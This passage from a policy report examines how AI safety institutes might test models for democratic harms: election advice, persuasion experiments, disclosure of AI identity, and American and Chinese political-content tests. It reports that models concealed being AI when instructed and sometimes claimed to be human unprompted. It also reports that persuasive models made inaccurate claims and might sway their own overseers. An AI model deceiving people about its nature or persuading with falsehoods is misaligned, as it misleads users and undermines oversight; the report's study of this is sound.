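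It also involved no public participation. Somebody who has been homeless might have asked how to register without a fixed address, and a Bengali speaker might have asked for the test in Bengali. Neither request takes technical skill, but a team of engineers could easily miss both. The institute could still do well on cooperation by giving its method to Canada's institute, which would have to write new questions because Canadian election law is different.

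An evaluation can also follow a democratic process and still produce worthless results. A citizens' panel might ask whether chatbots favour one party, and Parliament might debate the findings in public. But if the testers used twenty vaguely worded questions, the findings would not show whether the chatbots favoured a party.

### What governments have signed up to

The OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the most widely shared commitment and also the loosest. It comes from an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies and promotes trustworthy AI "while ensuring respect for human rights and democratic values". When the OECD (2024) revised the Recommendation's principles to deal more directly with safety and the integrity of information, they had 47 adherents, including the EU. A law firm's note, Cuatrecasas' *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), describes them as a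 political commitment without binding force, and a government can endorse them without testing any models.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone further with a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Several of its articles bear on evaluation:

- Article 5 requires governments to take measures to protect democratic processes, including people's "ability to freely form opinions".
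- Article 10 covers equality and discrimination.
- Article 16 requires them to assess and reduce risks to rights and democracy. Where appropriate, this includes considering the views of the people affected and testing systems before their first use.
- Article 19 asks for public discussion of important questions about AI.
- Article 25 provides for cooperation between the states that join.
- Article 26 requires independent oversight, with enough powers, expertise and money to work.

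The treaty therefore touches on all four meanings, though phrases such as "as appropriate" leave governments a lot of discretion. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, considered the protection of democratic processes a significant addition, and gave election interference and the manipulation of public opinion as examples of threats to those processes.

The treaty doesn't bind anyone yet. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada. Only the EU had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU isn't a member state.

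The treaty's exemptions may matter more to the institutes than the delay. Governments don't have to apply the treaty to work that protects their national security, although that work must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty doesn't cover defence. It also doesn't cover research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A cyber test of an unreleased model could qualify for both the national security and research exemptions. If a government describes more of its institute's work as national security, the treaty would cover less of it.

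The condition on research matters in practice, because agents that UK AISI was testing in the summer of 2026 acted against real people. A lawyer could reasonably argue that such testing would come back under the treaty, although the national-security exemption might still apply.

### Rating a harm to democracy

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers governments and companies an optional way to carry out the assessments that the treaty calls for. Assessors study where and how people will use a system, consult those it may affect, assess the possible harms and plan how to reduce them. They rate each harm on four things:

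- scale, or how serious it is;
- scope, which includes how many people it affects and for how long;
- reversibility, or how far anyone can put it right;
- probability.

The method treats human rights and democracy slightly differently. For human rights, assessors may consider both grave harms to a few people and mild harms to many. For democracy, they look mainly for widespread, long-lasting effects.

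This makes the 4% error rate in the election test look more serious. If two million people ask the chatbot how to vote, 4% get a wrong answer, and half of those act on it, 40,000 people could each lose a vote that can't be restored after the polls close.

However, the method is easier to apply to a system with one clear purpose, such as software that allocates benefits, than to a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything. The consultation step is also optional, so a company could follow much of the method without speaking to any voters. When the Council of Europe published the method in April, it had yet to publish the detailed guidance on whom to consult.

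The UK Government's founding paper for its institute contains some of the same ideas. As examples of possible work, it suggests platforms for collective input into risk assessment, a clear way for the public to report harms, and a panel of experts from different countries and disciplines to help with red-teaming.

### Lippmann, Dewey and the limits of expertise

The argument about how much ordinary people should contribute is a century old. Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had worked on propaganda in the First World War, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) that modern life had become too complicated for citizens to play the role democratic theory gave them, and that nobody had time to form a worthwhile opinion on every public question. He thought experts and officials should run things. Rather than judge the content of each law, the public should watch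 whether they kept to fair rules and support or oppose them accordingly.

The philosopher John Dewey replied to Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), accepting much of his description but rejecting his conclusion. Dewey wrote that experts who don't hear from the people they serve become "an oligarchy managed in the interests of the few". Experts may know best how to mend a shoe, but the person wearing it knows where it pinches. Dewey thought that a public forms when people notice they share a problem, and that part of democracy's role is to help them notice it.

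Lippmann and Dewey would both have let engineers run the cyber tests. Dewey said that most people don't need the skill to investigate, only the ability to judge what the findings mean for their common concerns. But the two would have disagreed about who should decide what is worth investigating. A follower of Lippmann would let UK AISI's staff choose and ask MPs to check that they had chosen honestly. A follower of Dewey would expect the staff to miss things and want them to hear from voters, patients or benefit claimants before choosing the tests.

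The case for involving the public depends on whether it knows something that testers need and can't easily find out for themselves. It probably does for election advice, but it has much less to contribute to the design of a cyber range. The international tests of 2025 offer some support for Dewey, since Kenya's staff added tasks about the kinds of fraud that Kenyans face, although those staff were also experts.

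Lippmann's position requires some openness from officials, although it is sometimes used to defend leaving everything to them. Even if the public judges only whether officials follow the rules, it has to know what the rules are. Because the American framework for testing models before release is secret, it fails even Lippmann's fairly undemanding standard.

Jensen and Reynolds (2025), in *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking*, argue that AI testing should be a modern form of voluntary association, free of direct control by government or business. They draw on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who thought such associations protected American democracy from both isolation and despotism. They want charitable foundations to fund several competing efforts and Congress to consider regular hearings on the results.

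Evaluation by voluntary groups would work well for election advice, because anyone can question a public chatbot, but badly for unreleased models or tests that depend on state secrets. Voluntary groups also aren't reliably democratic. Jensen and Reynolds acknowledge research on Germany in the 1920s and early 1930s, when the Nazis took over parts of a flourishing network of associations.

### Participation, procedure and results

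Political scientists distinguish several sources of legitimacy, or reasons why people might accept a public body's authority. Fritz Scharpf identified two, participation by the public ("government by the people") and good results for the public ("government for the people"). Vivien Schmidt later added a third, the quality of the process between participation and results, such as whether officials are open, fair and accountable.

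UK AISI relies mostly on results. Few voters had any say in its tests, but it finds real flaws and publishes a lot. The EU AI Office relies more on procedure, because companies can challenge how it reaches its decisions. Both are distantly linked to voters through elected politicians. The US center is in a weaker position than either, because people can't credit it for results they aren't allowed to see.

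Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, but good procedure can't make up for bad results. Bad procedure can also make people doubt everything else. In the imaginary election test, for example, the findings were accurate and useful, but a losing party that learned of them three months late would have good reason to ask what else the institute had withheld.

### What if citizens disagree?

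People in a democracy disagree about religion, immigration and the limits of free speech. A sceptic could say that any test of "democratic values" will therefore express the government's own opinions in technical terms.

Many useful tests don't depend on those disagreements, since a socialist and a conservative both want the right polling date. Reuben Binns, who studies the accountability of algorithms, draws on the philosophical idea of public reason, which holds that people with power should justify their decisions by principles that citizens with very different outlooks could accept. A test of whether a chatbot gives the correct registration deadline meets that standard, but a test that marks it down for opposing proportional representation does not.

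Harder cases fall in between, such as whether a refusal to repeat an insult protects a minority or suppresses an opinion. Testing political content raises enough of these cases to need separate treatment. Dewey thought democracy exists to deal with such conflicts by bringing them into the open. An institute can do this by publishing separate results for accuracy, equal treatment and openness to different opinions. If it combines them into one "democracy score", somebody has to decide how much each counts, and readers may never notice that decision.

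### What if the majority is wrong?

Public participation might also leave minorities worse off, even without ill will, because an average score works rather like a majority vote.

Suppose one model gives wrong election advice 2% of the time in English and 20% of the time in Bengali, while another is wrong 4% of the time in both. If 97% of the questions are in English and the rest are in Bengali, the first model's overall error rate is about 2.5%. It is more accurate than the second model on average, but it gives Bengali speakers wrong advice five times as often as the second does. A panel made up mostly of English speakers might be satisfied with the averages.

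The remedy is to exempt some tests from a vote. Human-rights law already limits what majorities may do, and the Council of Europe's treaty expressly leaves those rights intact. An institute could treat tests for discrimination as a fixed minimum, report results for each group, and let the public add other tests but not remove these. This wouldn't settle every case, because rights can conflict, and a court or parliament would still have to decide between them.

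So far, the threat to such tests in Britain has come from a minister rather than a majority. Peter Kyle narrowed the institute's published remit in 2025.

### Who should decide about catastrophes?

For the most dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a pathogen, the case for leaving evaluation to experts rather than a public vote is very strong. Mistakes could kill large numbers of people, much of the evidence is secret, and testers may have only a few days.

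But the experts' answer doesn't settle whether to release a model. Suppose they estimate that releasing it would add a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or an average of ten deaths a year. The model might also speed up medical research and save more lives than that, but people might still reasonably refuse to accept any added chance of such an attack. Knowing more biology wouldn't tell us whether the benefit justifies the risk. Companies such as OpenAI largely set their own risk thresholds. Parliament could instead set the acceptable level of risk in advance, which would leave the experts free to work quickly when a model arrived.

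This division of labour isn't strict, because testing also involves value judgements. A tester who decides that 40 failed attempts are enough has accepted some chance that the model can still succeed. That may be sensible, but it is a decision about how much risk to tolerate, and the tester may have made it because of a limited computing budget. Testers should disclose such choices publicly where they can. Where they can't, a committee of legislators with security clearance could examine the choices, which is a poor substitute for public debate but much better than no outside check.

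### What a security mandate leaves out

A national-security mandate starts with an enemy or a weapon, so it can miss harms that involve neither. For example, a chatbot might accidentally give voters the wrong deadline, or a model might work worse for one ethnic group or refuse to discuss a lawful opinion. These harms are often small for each person and spread over millions of people, so no single incident attracts attention. The British founding paper also raises the concern that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", which a cyber range can't measure.

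Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* described the first institutes as centred on both national security and democratic values, but also reported the complaint that their focus on safety sidelined bias, privacy and inequality. Oliver Ilott, then the British institute's director, defended the narrow focus at a Stanford conference in 2024. He argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on where people use it, and that a single body to handle them all "would be like duplicating government itself". He wanted each part of government to deal with AI in its own field.

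Another argument for a narrow mandate is political. Tests of speech and bias provoke opposition. An institute that tests only for risks from hacking and pathogens gives politicians such as Howard Lutnick, who complained of censorship, less to attack. It can also spend its few days with a new model on the dangers that only it can test for.

In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) found that much the same methods and infrastructure worked at Google DeepMind for evaluating established harms, such as bias, and emerging ones, such as help with bioweapons. They warned against working in silos. This gives a reason to doubt that the subjects need separate institutions. The paper is good evidence that one institute could do both kinds of work, but weak evidence that this would be politically safe, because it is a company's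 account of its own teams, which don't have to survive a change of government.

The American experience suggests that a narrow mandate only partly protects an institute. By June 2026 the US center was focusing on national security, but officials reportedly still halted its public reports. A security mandate may protect an institute from accusations of censorship, but it also gives officials a ready reason to keep its work secret.

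Ilott's division of labour is also difficult in practice, because the other parts of government need models, software and people who can run the tests. The Electoral Commission, Britain's election watchdog, could write the questions on election advice and publish the results, while UK AISI supplied technical help. The institute could then stay out of arguments about elections without leaving the subject untested. Developers might not want a second public body to see their unreleased models, but most of this testing could wait until the models were public.

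## Can institutes measure what AI does to voters and public debate?

AISI says on its website that it evaluates the risks AI poses to national security and public safety, but it has also studied voters since 2024, mostly with university researchers. Its experiments measure fairly well how much a conversation with a chatbot changes someone's opinion. They show much less about how people vote, and nobody yet has a good way to measure what AI does to public debate across a country.

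### How far one conversation moves an opinion

The largest experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults from December 2024 to May 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Science* in December 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model by text for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. In the treatment group, the model was instructed to argue for one side. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect was the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so if the treatment group ended at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect was 10 points.

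The most advanced models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points. In the version of their paper accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word text by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The researchers then looked for what made a model more persuasive.

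| What changed | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A GPT-4o version from seven months later, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| A second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
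| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

Post-training (further training after a model's main training) and prompting mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to each voter, both of which people have worried about a lot. Picking the best draft raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small group with modest computers could do the same, and no company's safeguards would stop it.

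Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but those claims were then less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

The falsehoods may result from the models saying so much, and may not be what changes people's minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

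*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by UK AISI and its partners, found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it, so its advantage seems to come from the volume of material it produces. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims they read had almost no relation to whether they thought the other side had lied.

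### From a survey answer to a vote

A 10-point effect is an average change in agreement, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. If everybody moves from 30 to 40, they all still disagree with the statement and a referendum would have the same result, but if everybody moves from 45 to 55, the result is reversed. Researchers therefore also have to count how many people cross the midpoint. In the contest with human experts, 48% of participants who had opposed a statement supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

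People may also hold firmer views about candidates than about policies they have seldom considered. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections.

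Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. The changes were larger in Canada, at about 5 points for Mark Carney and 7 for Pierre Poilievre. Poilievre's gain fell to 2.5 points when the researchers instructed the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence.

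These figures are closer to votes than opinion-scale ratings are, but they still record what people told a researcher just after the conversation. American voter records show who voted, so a study could check whether AI persuaded people to vote. The secret ballot prevents anyone from checking whom they voted for.

Researchers can observe some other political acts directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

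The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could still be about 0.5 in either direction, so this doesn't prove that opinions and actions are unrelated. But in the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, arguing with facts about the issue changed opinions the most and produced the fewest signatures. The gains in signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A test that measures only opinions would largely miss this influence on existing supporters, which can matter as much as changing minds when turnout is low.

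In the contest with human experts, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. A conversation in spring would therefore matter little in an autumn election, but one just before polling day might keep most of its effect.

### Do people have these conversations at all?

All these experiments paid people to have a political conversation, which few people do with a chatbot by choice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when people use a chatbot normally. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.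 Other users kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbot found an opening in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw an argument about basic income. Users with more openings saw over twice as many arguments, but their opinions didn't change any more than other users' did. The persuasion also had a commercial downside, because users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were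 less willing to recommend it.

This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, and it makes the larger figures from paid conversations much less alarming. However, the study could overstate or understate how much chatbots can sway voters. The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, so opinions of a candidate might be harder to shift. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could train a model to persuade, which might have a larger effect. The study also ended about five weeks before the midterm elections and did not test attempts to influence anyone's vote.

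Data on chatbot conversations also suggest that chatbots' political reach is limited. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026 in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that political use is mostly practical. Finding information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of requests.

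A campaign's effect on an election depends on how many voters it reaches and how much it persuades them. If one voter in ten had a conversation, and those conversations moved the vote among them by 2 percentage points, the national result would move by 0.2 points. That could decide a very close election, but not most elections.

### Chatbots as a source of political facts

Many more people may ask a chatbot for facts than argue with one. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the UK general election of July 2024. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs. The 13% is probably an upper estimate, because when the same survey asked where people had got political information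 over the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television.

The UK AISI team then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people. Participants researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) using either a chatbot or a search engine. They rated true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after the research. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and the chatbot users finished 6% to 10% faster.

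The trial found no difference in learning between chatbots and search, but it didn't show that they are equal. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. Their estimate was 0.02, but its 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The overall benefit of researching a topic was 0.26 on the same measure, so chatbots could be better than search by as much as half that benefit, or somewhat worse. The result is good evidence against the fear that chatbots lead people to believe falsehoods, at least for the topics and models in the trial. One author worked at Anthropic, whose Claude was among those models.

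In a follow-up, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user had no measurable effect on what people believed. This seems at odds with the persuasion experiments. The most likely explanation is that people looking up facts ask different questions, and read the answers differently, than people debating a single opinion with a chatbot.

Averages across four broad topics can also hide mistakes that cause someone to lose their vote. Before the 2026 midterms, the American non-profit States United tested for such mistakes more directly. Its *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions about how to vote, although their accuracy was improving. An institute could run this kind of test cheaply and repeat it before every election.

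Some voters may ask for a recommendation as well as facts. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 German survey respondents and asked which party each should choose. Following the advice would have given most of them a closer match with their own views, especially those with little interest in politics. But the advice was unfair to particular parties. The model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and almost never recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

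### Does a system admit that it is an AI?

People can't judge a political argument properly if they don't know who or what is making it. UK AISI's *RealityTest* (2026) measures whether models disclose that they are AI when asked. An earlier test, *Disclosure By Design* (2026), used 20 written prompts. For *RealityTest*, researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries a conversation with a partner who might be human or AI, and asked what they would say next to find out which. They collected 3,152 written and spoken replies in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French. Only 31% asked directly. Others tried questions such as "Are you married?" or suggested a video call.

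The researchers used the direct questions to test 17 text models and 6 speech models, which played roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Another model sorted the answers into clear admissions, evasions and claims to be human, and only clear admissions counted. Text models admitted to being AI 8% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, and speech models 10% to 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so for 13% of the questions and its GPT-5.1 for 86%, so developers seem able to raise the rate considerably.

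Question wording explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, while language explained only 1% to 3%. A tester who wrote a single question could easily give a model the wrong score.

After a single instruction never to admit to being AI, even the top-performing models admitted it only 3% to 27% of the time. Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?*, found that eight flagship models all followed instructions to conceal that they were AI. Seven also claimed to be human without such instructions when the task rewarded it.

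These results matter for elections because anyone running a covert campaign would presumably give the same instruction. But *RealityTest*'s scenarios come from customer service, triage, scams and AI companionship, and none has a model pretending to be a neighbour or a party volunteer. An honest answer also might not make the model's argument less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their persuasive effect. Disclosure is still useful because it lets people decide whether to continue the conversation.

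### Harms that still lack a good test

Concentration of power is probably the most serious harm that has no good test. In their study of human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could cause it. Rich campaigns, companies or states might get better systems than their rivals. Or everyone might have the same systems, but the companies supplying them would decide which positions a model will argue for.

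Institutes can test parts of this. The *Science* study suggests that model size alone gives a fairly small advantage and that a small model can catch up, which slightly weakens the first worry. Institutes can also check whether a model will argue for one party but not another. But they can't find out whether a few people are gaining influence over a country's politics without knowing who is using AI on whom, and how often. Companies and campaigns hold most of that information. There is no agreed way to measure political power, and no agreed level at which its concentration becomes unacceptable.

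Slow damage to trust is hard to measure for a different reason. Luettgau and colleagues asked people about their trust in institutions, experts and the media before and after they did research with a chatbot or a search engine, and found no difference between the two. But the research took less than 20 minutes on average, and trust might take years to wear away. A study lasting several years would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of scandals, recessions and changes of government.

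A longer experiment would solve only part of the problem. If convincing fake videos led people to doubt real ones, people who had never used AI would become more suspicious too. A control group of non-users would then suffer the same harm as users, and the experiment might find no effect. Researchers could compare places where a product arrived earlier or later, but those places would differ in other ways.

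Experiments on individuals have the same weakness when they are used to study public debate. They usually test one persuader arguing for one side, while in an election several campaigns would use AI at once. The campaigns might cancel each other out, or they might produce so many claims that people stop listening to any of them. Measuring how one person's opinion changes in a survey can't show which would happen.

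### Is this a job for a security institute?

One could reasonably object that UK AISI should keep its staff on weapons and cyber-attacks and leave research on voters to universities. Researchers ran the election experiments and the eight-week American study without a government institute. It is also uncomfortable for a government body to train models to change citizens' political opinions, even with their consent and a politically balanced set of issues.

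In *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI explained that it studies AI persuasion to help identify real risks and design safeguards based on evidence instead of speculation. It acknowledged there was little evidence of anyone using these systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale. But technology can change faster than academic research, and a foreign state that used a cheap open-weight model to influence an election would clearly be a security problem. A model that can out-argue skilled people might also persuade the staff who are supposed to oversee it.

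These reasons justify the persuasion research better than the study of voters looking up facts, which has little to do with security. That study may still have been worth doing, because it found less harm than many people expected, and a government considering new rules needs to know which dangers are small as well as which are large.

The best reason to keep some of this work in the institute is that somebody has to repeat it for every new model or update. The 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o came from an update to an existing product, and voters had no way to notice it. Academics get little credit for rerunning the same test, but that is an institute's ordinary work. Full trials with volunteers are too slow for the few days before a release, but an institute could quickly count how many checkable claims a model makes when it argues and how many are false. In the contest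 with human experts, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups. This count wouldn't predict who signs a petition, so the institute would still need occasional experiments that measure what people do.

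## Can a government test a model's political content fairly?

An institute can measure how far a model moves people's opinions without judging which opinions are right. Testing the model's own political answers is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer. The American and Chinese governments have three schemes between them for testing such answers. Each can involve asking a model many questions and grading its answers, but officials want very different things from the results.

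| | US tests of Chinese models | US purchasing rules | China's content tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials look for | Misleading claims that serve the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) | Ideological slant in models that federal agencies buy | Illegal content and breaches of "socialist core values" |
| Who writes the questions | Apparently the US center and its partners | Mostly the companies selling the models | The companies, following a national standard |
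| Pass mark | None | None | 90% |
| Cost of a bad result | Bad publicity | Possibly a lost contract | Trouble registering the service |

### American tests of Chinese models

American officials were scoring Chinese models by the middle of 2025. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) describes a memo on tests in which the State and Commerce Departments asked models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English. According to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias, memo shows*, officials recorded whether models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 engaged with each question and, if so, how closely the answer followed Beijing's talking points. A State Department official said the results might become public. Another official, who has since left the department, writes in Just Security that the US center tested R1 within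 a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

The center published its first scores on 30 September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The political part had 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The center built its private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, but NIST's announcement doesn't name the people who wrote the political questions.

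The main finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the underlying percentages, which are less dramatic. DeepSeek's V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. With 190 questions, chance could move the English score by up to about three points either way, so it might explain the English gap, but the Chinese gap is too large for that. The testers ran DeepSeek's models on their own computers, so the slant is in the models themselves, not in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

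In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with an expanded set of questions. CAISI defines the score as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic, so testing it only in English would have missed most of the problem. The comparison models were GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and DeepSeek's R1-0528, and R1-0528 scored about as high as Kimi in Chinese. Because the questions had changed, the difference between Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% is not evidence of a trend.

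Censorship often works by silence, which this score could miss, at least on that definition. A model that refused to discuss the Tiananmen protests would repeat no talking points and might score well. The separate score for engagement in the earlier government tests would detect the refusal.

The center's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and its joint report with Britain on Kimi K3, contain no political scores. The June 2026 halt on public reports can't fully explain this, because the V4 Pro report came out in May. Without these scores, there is little official evidence for the claim by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, that ideological alignment with the CCP "is deepening with every new model". The center's 2025 figures don't show this. When it reported on Kimi in December 2025, the most censored Chinese model it had tested was still R1-0528, from May of that year.

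Outsiders using their own questions have found much the same pattern. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap, which also found R1-0528 to be the most tightly controlled DeepSeek model up to that point. In the think tank CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, researchers asked about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about one in three answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about one in four, a problem that questions about China would miss. Some of these answers didn't mention the country in the question.

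It is less clear whether these models keep their slant when other companies build on them. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers struggled to remove the built-in guidance. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that said there was. The slant evidently survives some methods of adaptation better than others, so a score for the original model is a poor guide to products based on it.

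### The rules against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that the order is meant to stop agencies buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and that it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of them. The White House budget director issued instructions in December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the order's two principles:

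- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The second principle applies only to intentional slant, so it doesn't cover a slant that a model picks up by accident from its training data, though a civil servant reading the model's answers couldn't tell the difference. It also allows a company to sell an openly conservative or openly socialist model, provided that users can easily find the instructions that give the model that slant.

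The companies selling the models do most of the checking. Agencies must ask them for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of the company's own bias tests. Vought sets no standard questions or pass mark, so two agencies could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Hickok (2026) criticises the reliance on self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable.

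The contracts have some force, because an agency can end one if the company refuses to correct a breach. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to give their staff a way to report breaches. In May the Department of Energy passed the requirements on to its own buyers in *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The instructions don't bind national-security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. They also don't govern the general testing methods that agencies develop, which presumably leaves the US center free to design a better test. A NIST page lists the center's agreement to help with evaluation in federal purchasing, where it could use such a test.

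The order sets a rule about neutrality, but its example, as MeriTalk notes, focuses specifically on diversity, equity and inclusion. This is a problem because a company that wants to keep its contracts will look for left-wing slants first, and might correct them until its model leans the other way. No agency has to test in both directions, so the new slant might go unnoticed.

### China's question banks

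China's current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and officials use it when registering and testing them. The standard is formally only recommended, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards*, but a company that needs state registration has a strong reason to follow it. The officials' tests are separate from the work of China's AI safety association.

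| What the test checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for software | At least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% figure is a requirement in the main text, while the other numbers come from an appendix of reference methods. Companies compile the questions themselves and should update them at least once a month. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu were among the organisations that helped draft the standard.

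The first group of risks, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the "national image", but also promoting terrorism and pornography. The second group covers discrimination by gender, age, health and so on, which British or American testers would recognise from their own work. A single pass rate therefore measures both how well a model protects the public and how well it protects the party.

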